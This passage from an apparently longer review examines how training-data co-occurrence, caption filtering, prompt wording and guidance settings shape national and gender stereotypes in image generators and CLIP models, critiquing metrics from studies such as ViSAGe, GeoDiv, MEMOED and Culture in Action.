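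The choice of tests also affects how useful a filter seems. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared 5 billion English pairs chosen at random with 5 billion chosen by CLIP score. The filter reduced the average error on Western-oriented tests from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent, but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5 to 55.0 per cent. Both datasets were in English, so language can't explain the difference.

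Filtering out captions not in English mainly made models worse at identifying where a picture came from. On GeoDE, the error rate for naming the country rose from 68.9 to 78.2 per cent, while the error rate for naming the object rose from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. Object recognition also worsened slightly more for Europe than for Africa. These results suggest that the filter removes pictures with distinctive local features, but not that it makes African objects especially hard to recognise.

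### Adding languages without adding local writers

Collecting more data can help with rare material. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion unfiltered pairs made little difference on Western-oriented tests but clearly improved results on cultural ones. They also increased the share of seven rare languages, including Swahili, from 0.8 per cent in total to 1 per cent each. Errors in finding the right Filipino caption for a picture fell from 71 to 60 per cent, but errors in recognising African objects rose slightly, from 6.6 to 7.5 per cent.

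Other multilingual datasets contain few captions written by people who speak the languages. For *NeoBabel* (2025), a multilingual image generator, the developers had a model describe pictures in English and then translated the descriptions into other languages. *TowerVision* (2025) calls translation from English the most practical option because good multilingual data is scarce. A Hindi caption made this way may help people who write prompts in Hindi, but no Indian writer chose what it mentions.

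*MELLA* (2025) combines translated descriptions with alt-text that websites wrote in the local language, which provides cultural knowledge that translations lack. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) builds 22 million questions and answers around cultural items from different regions. These should help a model recognise a regional dish, but a collection built around distinctive items could also strengthen the model's association between those items and the region unless it includes ordinary things too.

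Local writers also leave things out of their captions. Kamath and colleagues found that translated captions did not fill the gaps they studied, although those gaps did not concern countries.

### Whether better recognition means weaker stereotypes

None of these tests measures geographic stereotypes, and Pouget and colleagues state that stereotypes were not their subject. A recognition test gives the model a picture, such as one of a Moroccan kitchen, and checks whether the model labels it a kitchen. A stereotype shows up in what the model puts in a picture when it is given the word "Morocco".

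Adding captions written by locals could improve a model's recognition of local scenes much more than it weakens stereotypes, because locals often have no reason to name their own country. If a resident of Fez captions a photograph with only the Arabic word for "kitchen", a model can learn from it what Moroccan kitchens look like. But the caption does not mention Morocco, so it does little to change what the model associates with the country's name.

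Even captions that name the country may have a limited effect on an image generator. In the invented corpus from the first section, 500 of the 10,000 captions containing "Morocco" also contain "tagine". Suppose developers add 10,000 translated captions by residents, all of which name Morocco and 100 of which mention a tagine. The dish's conditional frequency falls from 5 to 3 per cent, and its lift falls from 250 to about 143. Under the idealised formula for guidance at a scale of 2, tagines would still appear in about 82 per cent of generated pictures, down from 93 per cent.

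It is also unclear why a model gets better at naming a picture's country. It may have learned how ordinary streets differ between countries, or it may have learned to look for a few typical objects. To separate these explanations, researchers could train image generators on Pouget and colleagues' three datasets and count what appears in the generated pictures of each country. None of the studies above did this.

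The closest evidence concerns gender. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model preferred the label "male" to "female" for a random picture. Their largest model did so 85.0 per cent of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs and 86.6 per cent when trained on 100 billion, although the larger dataset made it better at recognising where pictures came from. The larger dataset did not weaken links between gender and occupations either. Filtering by CLIP score brought the preference closer to an even split, from 31 percentage points away to 14, but worsened results on cultural tests. These results are about gender rather than countries, but they show that better recognition does not always come with less bias.

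## Tracing model output back to co-occurrence in the training text

A geographic stereotype in a generated picture could come from the training captions or from how the model uses them. Researchers can tell these apart only with access to both the model and its training data. Most studies with that access are about gender or written text, not pictures of places.

Suppose 5 per cent of the training captions that name Morocco come with a picture of a tagine. A model that puts tagines in 5 per cent of its Moroccan pictures reproduces the skew in its data, while one that puts them in half exaggerates it. A model that draws pasta or an unidentifiable stew has probably used a common default because it learned too little about Moroccan food. Better captions would help a model that reproduces the skew, but might do little for one that exaggerates it.

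### Predicting gender bias from counts in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues, who also counted countries in LAION-400M, tested how well co-occurrence in the dataset predicts gender bias in models. They used the gender labels their classifier assigned to about 200 million people in the pictures. Two people checked the labels in 648 of the images. They sometimes thought a person's gender was unclear when the classifier had chosen one, but they never chose the opposite gender.

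The team then searched the captions for words that describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The larger of their two lists had 2,261 words that occurred at least 100 times. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

Next, they measured the bias of CLIP models trained on the same dataset. For a word c, the bias is

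d(c) = (mean similarity to pictures of women − mean similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the word and a picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the share that showed women.

In a linear fit, the share of women in the data explained 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's bias. The figure depended on which pictures represented women and men, and was highest when they came from LAION-400M itself. It was 64 and 63 per cent for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Curves explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation than straight lines.

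A good fit alone can't show whether the model reproduces the imbalances in its training data or exaggerates them. Suppose women appear in 30 per cent of the training pictures for "sailor" and 70 per cent of those for "nurse", but in 10 and 90 per cent of the pictures the model generates. If every other word followed the same pattern, a straight line would fit perfectly, even though the model doubled every imbalance. A good fit shows only that the counts predict which words lean further towards women or men than others.

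Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links, in which a word acquires a bias from other words that often appear with it. Place names might acquire associations in the same way. If "Marrakesh" often appears with tagines and "Morocco" often appears with "Marrakesh", a model could link Morocco to tagines even from captions that don't mention both.

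These results concern gender, so they support a similar claim about places only by analogy. The models treat place names like any other words, but gender is an easier case because it has two labels and millions of examples of each. The link between a country and a dish may depend on a few hundred captions.

The team tried to extend the analysis to race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not white. The dataset does contain strong associations of this kind. For example, people labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime-related captions as in the dataset overall. How far such associations carry over into the models remains unclear.

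### Why short prompts can make a model seem to exaggerate

Bias amplification means that a model enlarges an imbalance in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion for it by comparing generated pictures of 62 occupations with training pictures from LAION. Women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers but only 10 per cent of the generated ones. This seems paradoxical, because training rewards a model for matching its data.

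For each occupation, they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of generated pictures that show women and T the percentage of training pictures that do. For engineers, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points, leaving out those where the model and the data leaned in opposite directions.

Most of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. The team's prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, but about 60 per cent of the training captions did. Caption writers were especially likely to mention gender when it was unexpected, an example of markedness. They mentioned it for 68 per cent of female mechanics and 30 per cent of male ones.

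Among the training pictures of engineers, women appeared in 40 per cent of those whose captions mentioned gender, but in only 10 per cent of the rest. Women also appeared in 10 per cent of the generated pictures of engineers, so the model had reproduced the share found in training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt.

Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. Training captions with the word "president" included the heads of companies and local business associations, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

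| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts and captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts and the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts and similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions that don't mention gender used as prompts | 2.05 |

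The 0.68 is partly due to how easy the task is. When a caption includes "female mechanic", the model only has to follow the instruction, and it did so 98 per cent of the time. The 2.05 better reflects what the model does when the caption doesn't specify a gender, and it suggests slight exaggeration. With short prompts, two of the four wordings still showed statistically significant amplification after both corrections.

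Regardless of the explanation, a user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, and most users write short prompts. But the explanation suggests a different remedy, because adding captions about "female engineers" would raise the share of women in the data without necessarily changing the images generated for "engineer".

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the same figures as straightforward amplification. It defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, and gives the drop from 25 to 10 per cent as an example. Whether the results for engineers fit this definition depends on which captions one compares with the prompt.

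There appears to be no similar test for countries, but the same mismatch could arise. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 captions naming Morocco are short, such as "Moroccan dinner", and 15 per cent of their pictures show a tagine. The other 8,000 are more detailed, such as "Staff canteen at a car factory in Tangier, Morocco", and 2.5 per cent of their pictures show one. Tagines then appear in 5 per cent of all the pictures. If a model produces a tagine in 15 per cent of its pictures for the prompt "dinner in Morocco", it would seem to triple the association, although it matches the rate for short captions exactly. Basu and colleagues note that in their own comparison with Stable Diffusion v1.3, the captions of the real pictures could likewise contain more detail than the prompts.

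### Exaggeration from the settings used to generate pictures

Claims of amplification also depend on the baseline researchers use. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out that some well-known studies compare generated pictures with real-world statistics. Such a comparison can show that a model misrepresents a profession, but not whether the model enlarged the skew in its training data or copied it.

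Roos and colleagues found that changing only the settings for generating pictures, while keeping the trained model fixed, could strengthen or weaken a bias. They tested Stable Diffusion and smaller models trained on deliberately skewed collections, such as handwritten digits with each number usually shown in a particular colour. They expected stronger classifier-free guidance to strengthen a bias, because guidance steers pictures towards what is typical of a prompt. They expected extra random noise during generation to weaken it by producing more unusual pictures.

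This fits the idealised formula for guidance, but results for pictures of engineers suggest that the formula overstates the effect. If women make up 10 per cent of engineers in training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, and half of people overall, the formula predicts that a guidance scale of 2 would reduce their share of generated engineers to about 1 per cent. In the pictures Seshadri and colleagues generated, the share was still 10 per cent. If they used guidance, as Stable Diffusion's sample code does, the model exaggerated far less than the formula predicts. The earlier predictions for tagines may be too high for the same reason, although guidance has much more to exaggerate for a dish with a lift of 250 than for gender.

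### Rare things and what models draw instead

A model can only exaggerate an association it has learned. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues examined how much training data models need to learn a concept. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted the training pairs in which each concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

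Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

where f is the number of pairs containing the concept, and a and b are constants for each model and test. Every tenfold increase in data therefore brings about the same improvement.

Suppose performance rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in pictures, and this rule applies to each country's kitchens separately. Re-LAION's sample had 30,818 pictures of American kitchens and 144 of Moroccan ones, so performance would be 23 points lower for Morocco. Another 1,000 pictures would raise performance by 9 points for Morocco but only 0.1 for the United States. The 10-point figure is invented, and the study did not divide concepts by country.

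Models might do better on frequent concepts simply because datasets with many pictures of a concept also contain some that closely resemble the test pictures. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a 200-million-image version of LAION. Models trained on the rest performed much worse overall, but still did better on frequent concepts than on rare ones.

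The evidence is stronger for CLIP than for image generators. CLIP is tested on whether it chooses the right label or caption. The main results for the generators use an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, which is a poor measure of whether it shows the right thing. Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts followed a similar trend, as did human ratings.

Co-occurrence frequency explains only part of a model's behaviour. Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognises common objects less well when they appear beside unlikely ones, and tried to correct this by training it further on photographs with unlikely objects pasted in. The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely pairs fell from 10 points to 1 on new pictures edited in the same way, but the extra training made little difference on fully generated scenes. They also cite Wiedemer and colleagues, who found that CLIP does better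 on combinations absent from its training data when the individual parts are common. A model may therefore be able to handle a Moroccan dentist's surgery even if its training data contained none, provided the data included enough examples of both Morocco and dentists.

The closest test for places comes from Rege and colleagues, who counted how often the names of their 300 cultural items appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. People from each item's country then rated how likely a generated picture was to show that item. The table gives the rank correlation between the counts and the ratings.

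| Type of item | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Art | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Models drew foods more recognisably when captions mentioned them more often. For art and architecture, recognisability had almost no relationship to caption frequency, perhaps because many of these items are individual works or buildings that hardly appear in the captions. Each type has only 50 items, so the true correlations could easily differ from the measured ones by 0.2. The developers of the two newer models have not published their training data, so the LAION counts are only a substitute for the counts in that data.

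These ratings measure whether a model can draw a dish when someone asks for it by name, not whether it adds the dish to other pictures of the country. But a model can't use a dish as a stereotype unless it can draw it.

Rege and colleagues also describe a model drawing something more familiar than what the prompt requested. When asked for "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling, it drew a bank. When the prompt also mentioned Ghana, it drew a man. It drew food only after the prompt added that banku is a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater thought the result looked like a generic dumpling.

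### Foods and clothing for 110 cultures in a language model

The most detailed attempt to trace cultural associations to training data concerns a language model, which learns from text alone. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B because its training text, Dolma, is public and searchable. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, mostly defined by country, they collected 300 answers about food and 300 about clothing, and they call each food or garment in the answers a symbol.

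Their method, MEMOED, looks for documents that could have taught the model to connect a symbol with a culture. It first compares how often a document mentions that culture and others:

log₂ (mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

If the score is zero or more, the document counts as long as the culture and the symbol appear within 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of each other. If the score is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. Below −1, the document does not count. For example, an article that mentions India six times and other cultures three times scores 1, so it counts if naan appears within 2,048 tokens of a mention of India. An article with three mentions of India and five of other cultures scores about −0.7, so naan must appear within two sentences of a mention of India.

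For each culture for which the model produced the symbol, MEMOED then divides the number of these documents by the total number containing the symbol. It classes the symbol as memorised for a culture if the result is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. By this test, the model had memorised biryani for India but had not memorised roast turkey for any culture. When only a few cultures share a symbol, MEMOED instead picks the culture with the highest result.

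| Result | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different symbols in the answers | 2,370 | 1,002 |
| Symbols memorised for a culture | 46% | 26% |
| Symbols produced for at least half of the cultures | 4% | 11% |
| Average share of answers with a symbol memorised for that culture | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Average share with a common symbol tied to no culture | 79% | 91% |
| Average share with a symbol memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |
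| Cultures with at least one memorised symbol | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |

The model had memorised many distinctive foods but seldom produced them. Most of its answers were things like chicken, rice, jeans or a shirt. Li and colleagues call these diffuse associations, and found that the more common such a word was in the training text, the more cultures the model produced it for. Nearly all the common clothing words appeared at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

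They object that these answers are uninformative, but people in most countries do eat chicken and wear shirts. The prompt also describes a neighbour, who may live in the same English-speaking country as the writer. The model's answers in this test were more often bland than stereotyped.

Individual cultures differ widely from these averages. About 42 per cent of the food answers for Mexico named a memorised symbol, compared with almost 30 per cent for India, 11.5 per cent for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. For clothing in the United States, one of the cultures mentioned most often in the training text, the figure was only 3 per cent, and 96 per cent of answers named common garments. This may be another effect of markedness, since the model also gives jeans and T-shirts as the default for other cultures.

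The model had generally memorised more symbols for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. These cultures' symbols also appeared more often in answers about other cultures. For instance, the model sometimes mentioned kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan, in answers about South Koreans.

Part of the advantage of frequent cultures may come from the method, because MEMOED, unlike lift, does not adjust for how often a culture appears. Suppose "stew" occurs in 1,000 documents, and one culture appears in 1 per cent of all documents and another in 0.1 per cent. By chance, about 10 of the stew documents would mention the first culture and about 1 the second. The first culture would stand out more, even though the lift is 1 for both. This might help explain why the method classed "business suit" as memorised for Japan and "western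 style bridal gown" for India.

MEMOED can also miss shared dishes. If the model produces a dish for 20 cultures, and three score equally high and the other 17 equally low, the three are only 2.4 standard deviations above the average. That is too low for the dish to count as memorised for any of them. This could affect couscous, which several North African countries share.

To check the classification, Li and colleagues asked 257 U.S. residents born in eight of the countries which symbols were typical of their culture. Agreement was good for clothing (F1 score of 0.85) and fair for food (0.67). The main correlations also held for a later version of OLMo trained on somewhat different text.

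MEMOED shows where an association probably came from, but not whether the model exaggerates it. To test for exaggeration, Li and colleagues would have had to compare how often the model mentions tacos in answers about Mexicans with how often tacos are mentioned in similar passages in the training text.

### Whether captions would work in the same way

An image generator could learn from captions as OLMo-7B did from documents only if, among other things, the pictures showed what their captions mention. They usually seem to. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and caption shared no concept in only 5 per cent of LAION-400M's pairs, but in 14 per cent of pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, the subset of attractive images used to train some versions of Stable Diffusion.

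Captions would also need enough context to connect places with ordinary things. From a long document, a model can learn that a family in Fez had bread for breakfast even if the writer names the city only once, several paragraphs earlier. A caption is usually a single phrase, and more than half of the captions that Basu and colleagues sampled identify no country. A model may therefore learn fewer everyday associations for each place from captions than from documents, so a larger share of the associations it does learn may be distinctive ones.

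The models would also have to produce their output in similar ways. OLMo-7B picks words roughly in proportion to their learned probabilities, which favours common words such as "chicken". Guidance in an image generator favours whatever sets a prompt apart, so it should produce fewer common defaults and more distinctive symbols. An image generator also has to fill in details that a sentence can leave out, such as the table and wallpaper in a picture of "She eats couscous". It could combine a distinctive dish with a default room.

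Finally, co-occurrence counts from LAION might not reflect what Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned, because OpenAI trained that encoder on unpublished image-caption pairs. Qu and Xie tested two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One was built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and the other on OpenAI's CLIP. Pointwise mutual information in LAION-400M's captions predicted accuracy about equally well for both. On questions about text in pictures, the correlation was 0.70 for the LAION version and 0.76 for the OpenAI version. The two sets of captions therefore probably contain similar associations, at least between common words.

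A direct test for places would need three figures for each object and country: how often the object appears in training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, in pictures generated without guidance, and in pictures generated with guidance at the usual strength. If the first two matched and the third was much higher, guidance would explain the exaggeration. If the object was common in the training pictures but rare in both sets of generated ones, the model would be drawing on something other than those training pictures.

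## National stereotypes in generated pictures

Nobody appears to have collected all three figures for places, but several studies have examined what image generators produce when a prompt names a nationality or country. Their results are hard to interpret, since an object may appear in a picture of a country simply because it is common there.

### Testing for known stereotypes

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 135 nationalities. The team started from SeeGULL, an existing collection of written stereotypes with 1,994 attributes. Some of these, such as "sombrero", are easy to recognise in a picture, while others, such as "attractive", are not. The team kept only the 385 that all three annotators agreed a picture could show. These include "poor" and "fashionable", which a viewer has to infer from clothes and surroundings.

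The team generated 15 pictures per nationality with prompts such as "a photo of a Mexican person". Annotators then saw each picture next to the attributes stereotypically linked to that nationality, mixed with an equal number of random ones from the list, and selected those they could see. They did not know which nationality the prompt had named. For each nationality, the team calculated

ratio = average selection rate of stereotyped attributes ÷ average selection rate of random attributes

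On average, stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones, but the results varied widely.

| Nationality | Stereotyped attributes | Random attributes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | 38% | 1% | 27 |
| Mexican | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Indian | 15% | 1% | 12 |
| Nigerian | 8% | 0.3% | 27 |
| French | 6% | 7% | 0.9 |
| Spanish | 2% | 14% | 0.1 |
| Moroccan | 1% | 0% | undefined |

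Like lift, the ratio can be misleadingly high for something rare. The ratio for Nigerians is 12 times that for Mexicans, although stereotyped attributes were less than half as common in pictures of Nigerians. If annotators had selected random attributes for Nigerians 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.3 per cent, the ratio for Nigerians would have been 8. For 18 nationalities, including the French and Spanish, random attributes were more common than stereotyped ones.

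The average rates can also mislead. SeeGULL lists 46 stereotypes of Mexicans that a picture could depict, but no single picture could show them all, so the average can be low even if a few appear constantly. For Sudanese people, "thin", "skinny" and "underweight" count as three attributes, although an annotator could select all three because of one slim figure. Single attributes are easier to interpret. For example, annotators selected "poor" about half the time for pictures of Bangladeshis.

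Jha and colleagues also tried replacing the annotators with captioning software. The software linked Indians to cows and elephants that were not necessarily in the pictures, so it may itself encode stereotypes.

### When the prompt asks for something else

Jha and colleagues tested whether users can avoid a stereotype by describing a different kind of person. For each nationality, they generated three sets of pictures: a default set ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotyped set ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a non-stereotyped set ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They encoded the pictures with CLIP and calculated the average cosine similarity between each pair of sets.

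| Nationality | Default and stereotyped | Default and non-stereotyped | Stereotyped and non-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudanese | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.961 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.910 |
| Moroccan | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.907 |
| Swiss | 0.883 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| American | 0.880 | 0.840 | 0.800 |

For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were more similar to the stereotyped set than to the non-stereotyped one. The team calls this a "stereotypical pull". Moroccans and Japanese people were among the exceptions.

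The last column has the evidence that the pull toward the stereotype is stronger for poorer countries. Rich and poor Bangladeshis look much alike in the pictures, while rich and poor Swiss people look quite different, so the added word changes the pictures of Bangladeshis less. Similarities between the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets were generally high for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The difference between the first two columns does not show a stronger pull for poorer countries, as it is about 0.03 for Bangladeshis and 0.05 for the Swiss, whose stereotype is wealth.

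CLIP may account for some of this. If its training data contained few pictures of Bangladesh, it may encode all Bangladeshi scenes as similar, even when a person would notice differences. The comparison also depends on the words chosen. An attribute unrelated to a nationality could make a picture look unusual, and so less like the default, even if the default was not stereotyped.

### Cars and houses

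In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found that stereotypes in pictures of possessions also persisted when they reworded the prompts. They asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of a man of a given nationality with his car. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition, like the run-down Indian cars from Stable Diffusion v1.3. Prompts about a man and his house gave similar results.

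When the prompt asked for an African man with his "fancy house" or "mansion", the model still generated a simple or broken-down building. Adding the word "wealthy" put the man in a suit but did not improve the house. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion did find a suitable photograph, so such pictures exist on the web, although this doesn't show how many were in the training data.

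The paper illustrates each of these prompts with only one or two randomly chosen pictures, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide figures for four newer models. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten things, including cars, houses and cooking pots, in 16 countries, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the wealth and physical condition shown in each. Its ratings agreed fairly well with ratings by people from those countries.

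Generated pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorer and more worn than those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. None of the models showed a wide range of wealth within any country. Across the models, 77 per cent of the cars in pictures of Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85 per cent of those in pictures of the United States were on paved roads. FLUX.1, one of the newer models, made pictures that looked wealthier and better maintained but were less varied.

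### Prompts that name no country

Most prompts don't mention a country, so the model fills in a setting. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 pictures each of several household objects without naming a place, and used CLIP to compare them with pictures from prompts that named North America, Asia or Africa. The North American versions were the closest match for 96 per cent of the kitchens and 99 per cent of the front doors. None of the prompts named Europe, so some of the kitchens may have looked just as European.

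Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) surveyed 540 people in 27 countries for *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*. Participants saw pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had generated of ten common things, such as a house, a road and a wedding. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected that thing in their own surroundings. Half of the prompts named the participant's country.

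| Participants' country | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Pictures generated without a country name in the prompt resembled the United States most, followed by India. This fits markedness if most kitchens captioned just "kitchen" are American. India's high score is harder to explain. English-language Indian web pages may contribute many captions without a country name, or Indian participants may have given higher ratings than others. The ratings correlated with population (0.64) but not with GDP per person.

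Comparing ratings within each country avoids the problem of people using the scale differently. Naming the country in the prompt raised the average rating by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and by 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. But the prompts that named a country also asked for a "typical" house or road, so part of the increase could come from that word.

People found the pictures more like home when their country was named, which suggests that country names do more than add stereotypes. However, the survey provides little evidence about the countries where other studies find the most stereotyping. South Africa was the only African country with enough participants, and nobody from Egypt or Morocco responded.

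### Changing the language of the prompt

A prompt written in a country's language can suggest that country without naming it. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested seven image generators with prompts such as "A photo of a German person". The prompts covered 171 nationalities or cultural groups, and native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages. If the generators responded only to a prompt's meaning, their pictures of a German person would look much the same whether the prompt was in English or Finnish.

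For each picture, they calculated

SoS = cos(picture, average picture for the group named) − cos(picture, average picture for the prompt's language)

using CLIP encodings. A negative score means that the picture resembles others made from prompts in the same language more than it resembles others of the same group. The average was negative for six of the seven models. The exception was AltDiffusion, which its developers had trained on several languages.

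The team reports that all the other models had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. But it calls the tendency "strong" for any combination of model and language that ranks in the lowest quarter, so about a quarter of the combinations had to qualify, however weak the effect was. The content of the pictures is more informative than this label.

The team had another model describe each picture, then looked for words that were unusually common for one language. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and trees appeared in more than 68 per cent of the pictures that one version of Stable Diffusion made from them. Hindi prompts produced saris, and even with AltDiffusion, the descriptions mentioned one for more than 16 per cent of the Hindi prompts. Indians were only one of the 171 groups in the prompts, so most of the Hindi prompts that led to saris must have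 asked for someone from elsewhere.

Holtermann and colleagues also checked how many of SeeGULL's drawable stereotypes were among the words typical of each language. FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 61.9 per cent of the Chinese stereotypes, while no model's pictures covered any of the Finnish ones. These percentages are a poor guide to how stereotyped the pictures are, because the lists differ. The only Finnish stereotype listed was "sauna", so the snowy forests did not count, while the Chinese list included vague words such as "bright", "short" and "clear".

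Some effects of the prompt's language were not national stereotypes. Kandinsky 3, a Russian model, often generated butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, perhaps because it could not interpret them.

Captions may explain the snow and saris. They tend to describe places where their language is spoken, so Finnish text is probably linked to Finnish scenery even when it does not name the country. An English-language filter removes most of these captions, but the few that remain could be enough for a model to connect Finnish words with Finland without learning what they mean. This would also explain why the effect was weaker in AltDiffusion, except in languages it was not trained on, such as Finnish and Hindi.

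### Telling an accurate association from a stereotype

Many Indian women wear saris, and Finland has a lot of snowy forest, so a model that never drew either would also be inaccurate. A ratio like the one in *ViSAGe* can't show whether a model draws such things too often, because even an accurate model would put more sombreros in pictures of Mexicans than in pictures of Danes. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these attributes are undesirable in a picture.

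Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, therefore compare generated pictures with the real world. For an attribute A and a group C, they define

stereotype score = max(0, share of generated pictures of C with A − real share of C with A)

The score counts overrepresentation only when it matches a stereotype. If a model drew too many female doctors, that would be a bias but not a stereotype, because the common stereotype is that doctors are men. By this measure, newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 still produced strong national stereotypes, including turbans and religious clothing for Iranians. The stereotyping was worse for nationalities with less presence on the internet.

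The real share can be hard to find. Censuses record how many doctors are women, but not how many Iranians wear a turban. Even when statistics exist, there may be several to choose from. Many Nigerian roads are unpaved, so a figure of 77 per cent for cars on dirt or gravel might be reasonable as a share of the country's roads, but it would be much too high as a share of traffic if most driving is on paved city roads.

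*GeoDiv* measures variety, so it doesn't need real-world figures. Its score is 0 if every picture has the same feature and 1 if all the possible features are equally common. But real countries vary more in some features than in others. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 88 per cent of British houses were brick and 99 per cent of Egyptian ones were stone. Both results would lower the score, even though brick is the usual material for British houses. The Egyptian pictures, however, leave out the brick and concrete buildings in which many Egyptians live.

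*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) compared generated pictures with real photographs of the same activities. It covered 576 activities, such as greetings, dances and eating at home, in 16 countries, and tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. A language model first listed details that an image generator might overdo for each country and activity. A program then scored how strongly each detail appeared in a generated picture and subtracted the average score for real photographs from the web. The picture's exaggeration score was the largest of these differences.

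The most exaggerated details included red lanterns at Chinese meals, cuckoo clocks at German ones, Himalayan mountains behind people eating in Nepal, and pickup trucks in American scenes. For all six models, exaggeration was higher on average for countries in the Global South than in the Global North, but the gap was often small. For GPT-Image-1, average exaggeration was 0.07 for the South and 0.06 for the North.

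The real photographs may be somewhat stereotyped themselves. The team searched Google in English and the local language, then kept the five results with the highest CLIP scores. But Malakouti and colleagues also found that such scores tend to be higher for exaggerated pictures. This would be expected if CLIP's scores approximate pointwise mutual information, since a red lantern makes a picture more distinctively Chinese. Selecting photographs this way probably makes the comparison too lenient, so the true exaggeration could be greater than measured.

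Residents can judge exaggeration without statistics or photographs, but they often disagree. Malakouti and colleagues had two people from the country concerned rate how exaggerated each picture was, and the correlation between the two raters' scores was only 0.34. The correlation between the researchers' program and the human ratings was almost as high, at 0.29. Iranians gave the highest average rating for exaggeration, 3.03 out of 5, and Nigerians the lowest, 1.97. The low Nigerian figure is compatible with the finding about dirt roads, because raters might not see a poor road as an exaggerated cultural detail.

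Judgments also depend on which part of a country the rater comes from. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), the only Swiss German in a group of raters noticed that pictures of Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. The French-speaking Swiss raters didn't notice. The wording of the question matters too. Rege and colleagues asked whether the item in a picture could be found in the rater's country, and treated as a separate question whether the picture was more stereotypical than accurate. Raters in India would answer yes to the first question for a sari, even if the model drew one on every Indian woman.

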